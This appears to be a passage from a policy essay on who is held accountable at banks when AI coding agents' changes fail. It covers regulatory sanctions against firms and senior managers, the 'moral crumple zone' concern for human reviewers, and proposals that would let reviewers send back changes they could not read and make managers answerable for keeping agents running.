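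In the published cases so far, regulators have penalised firms and senior managers rather than the staff closest to the failure. The SEC sanctioned Knight, not the technician who missed a server. The PRA fined TSB's chief information officer but none of the people who tested the platform. Macfarlanes reports that in April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime and 16 into other people, although banks employ far more of the latter. The regime is meant to hold senior managers accountable, since a chief operations officer can hire reviewers or limit the use of AI agents and a reviewer can't.

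These cases cover only public sanctions. A bank can dismiss a reviewer or cut a bonus without disclosing it, and a manager trying to prove they took reasonable steps has an incentive to point to a clear rule that the reviewer broke. Stricter accountability for senior managers could therefore make things worse for reviewers. Nobody seems to have studied how often this happens to software reviewers.

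Farrag and Saber find the vendors' documents consistent with Elish's concern, with two qualifications. First, vendors' terms place responsibility on the customer, usually an organisation, so the terms alone don't make any individual the crumple zone. Second, how much control the person has depends largely on configuration, such as whether the platform requires an approval and whether it withdraws that approval when somebody changes the code afterwards. A bank can change both settings, which is easier than making reviewers more attentive.

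If the engineer, the reviewer and the manager can each blame the agent for a failure, no one at the bank has a personal reason to slow it down. But it might seem unfair to hold individuals responsible for failures that nobody could have foreseen. The reasonable steps test addresses both concerns by judging people on what they could have done. It would excuse a reviewer who read a change properly and missed a subtle fault, but not one who approved 400 lines in 90 seconds with no other changes waiting.

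The test is harder on a reviewer who approved 400 lines in 90 seconds because thirty more changes were waiting. That reviewer could have refused, but a bank is entitled to expect this only if refusing is a realistic choice. To make it realistic, the bank can let reviewers send back any change they haven't had time to read, with no effect on their performance ratings. It can also require them to report when the queue is too long to review in their working hours. Once a reviewer has made that report, the manager who received it is responsible for the decision to keep the agents running, and the bank should record the decision under that manager's name.
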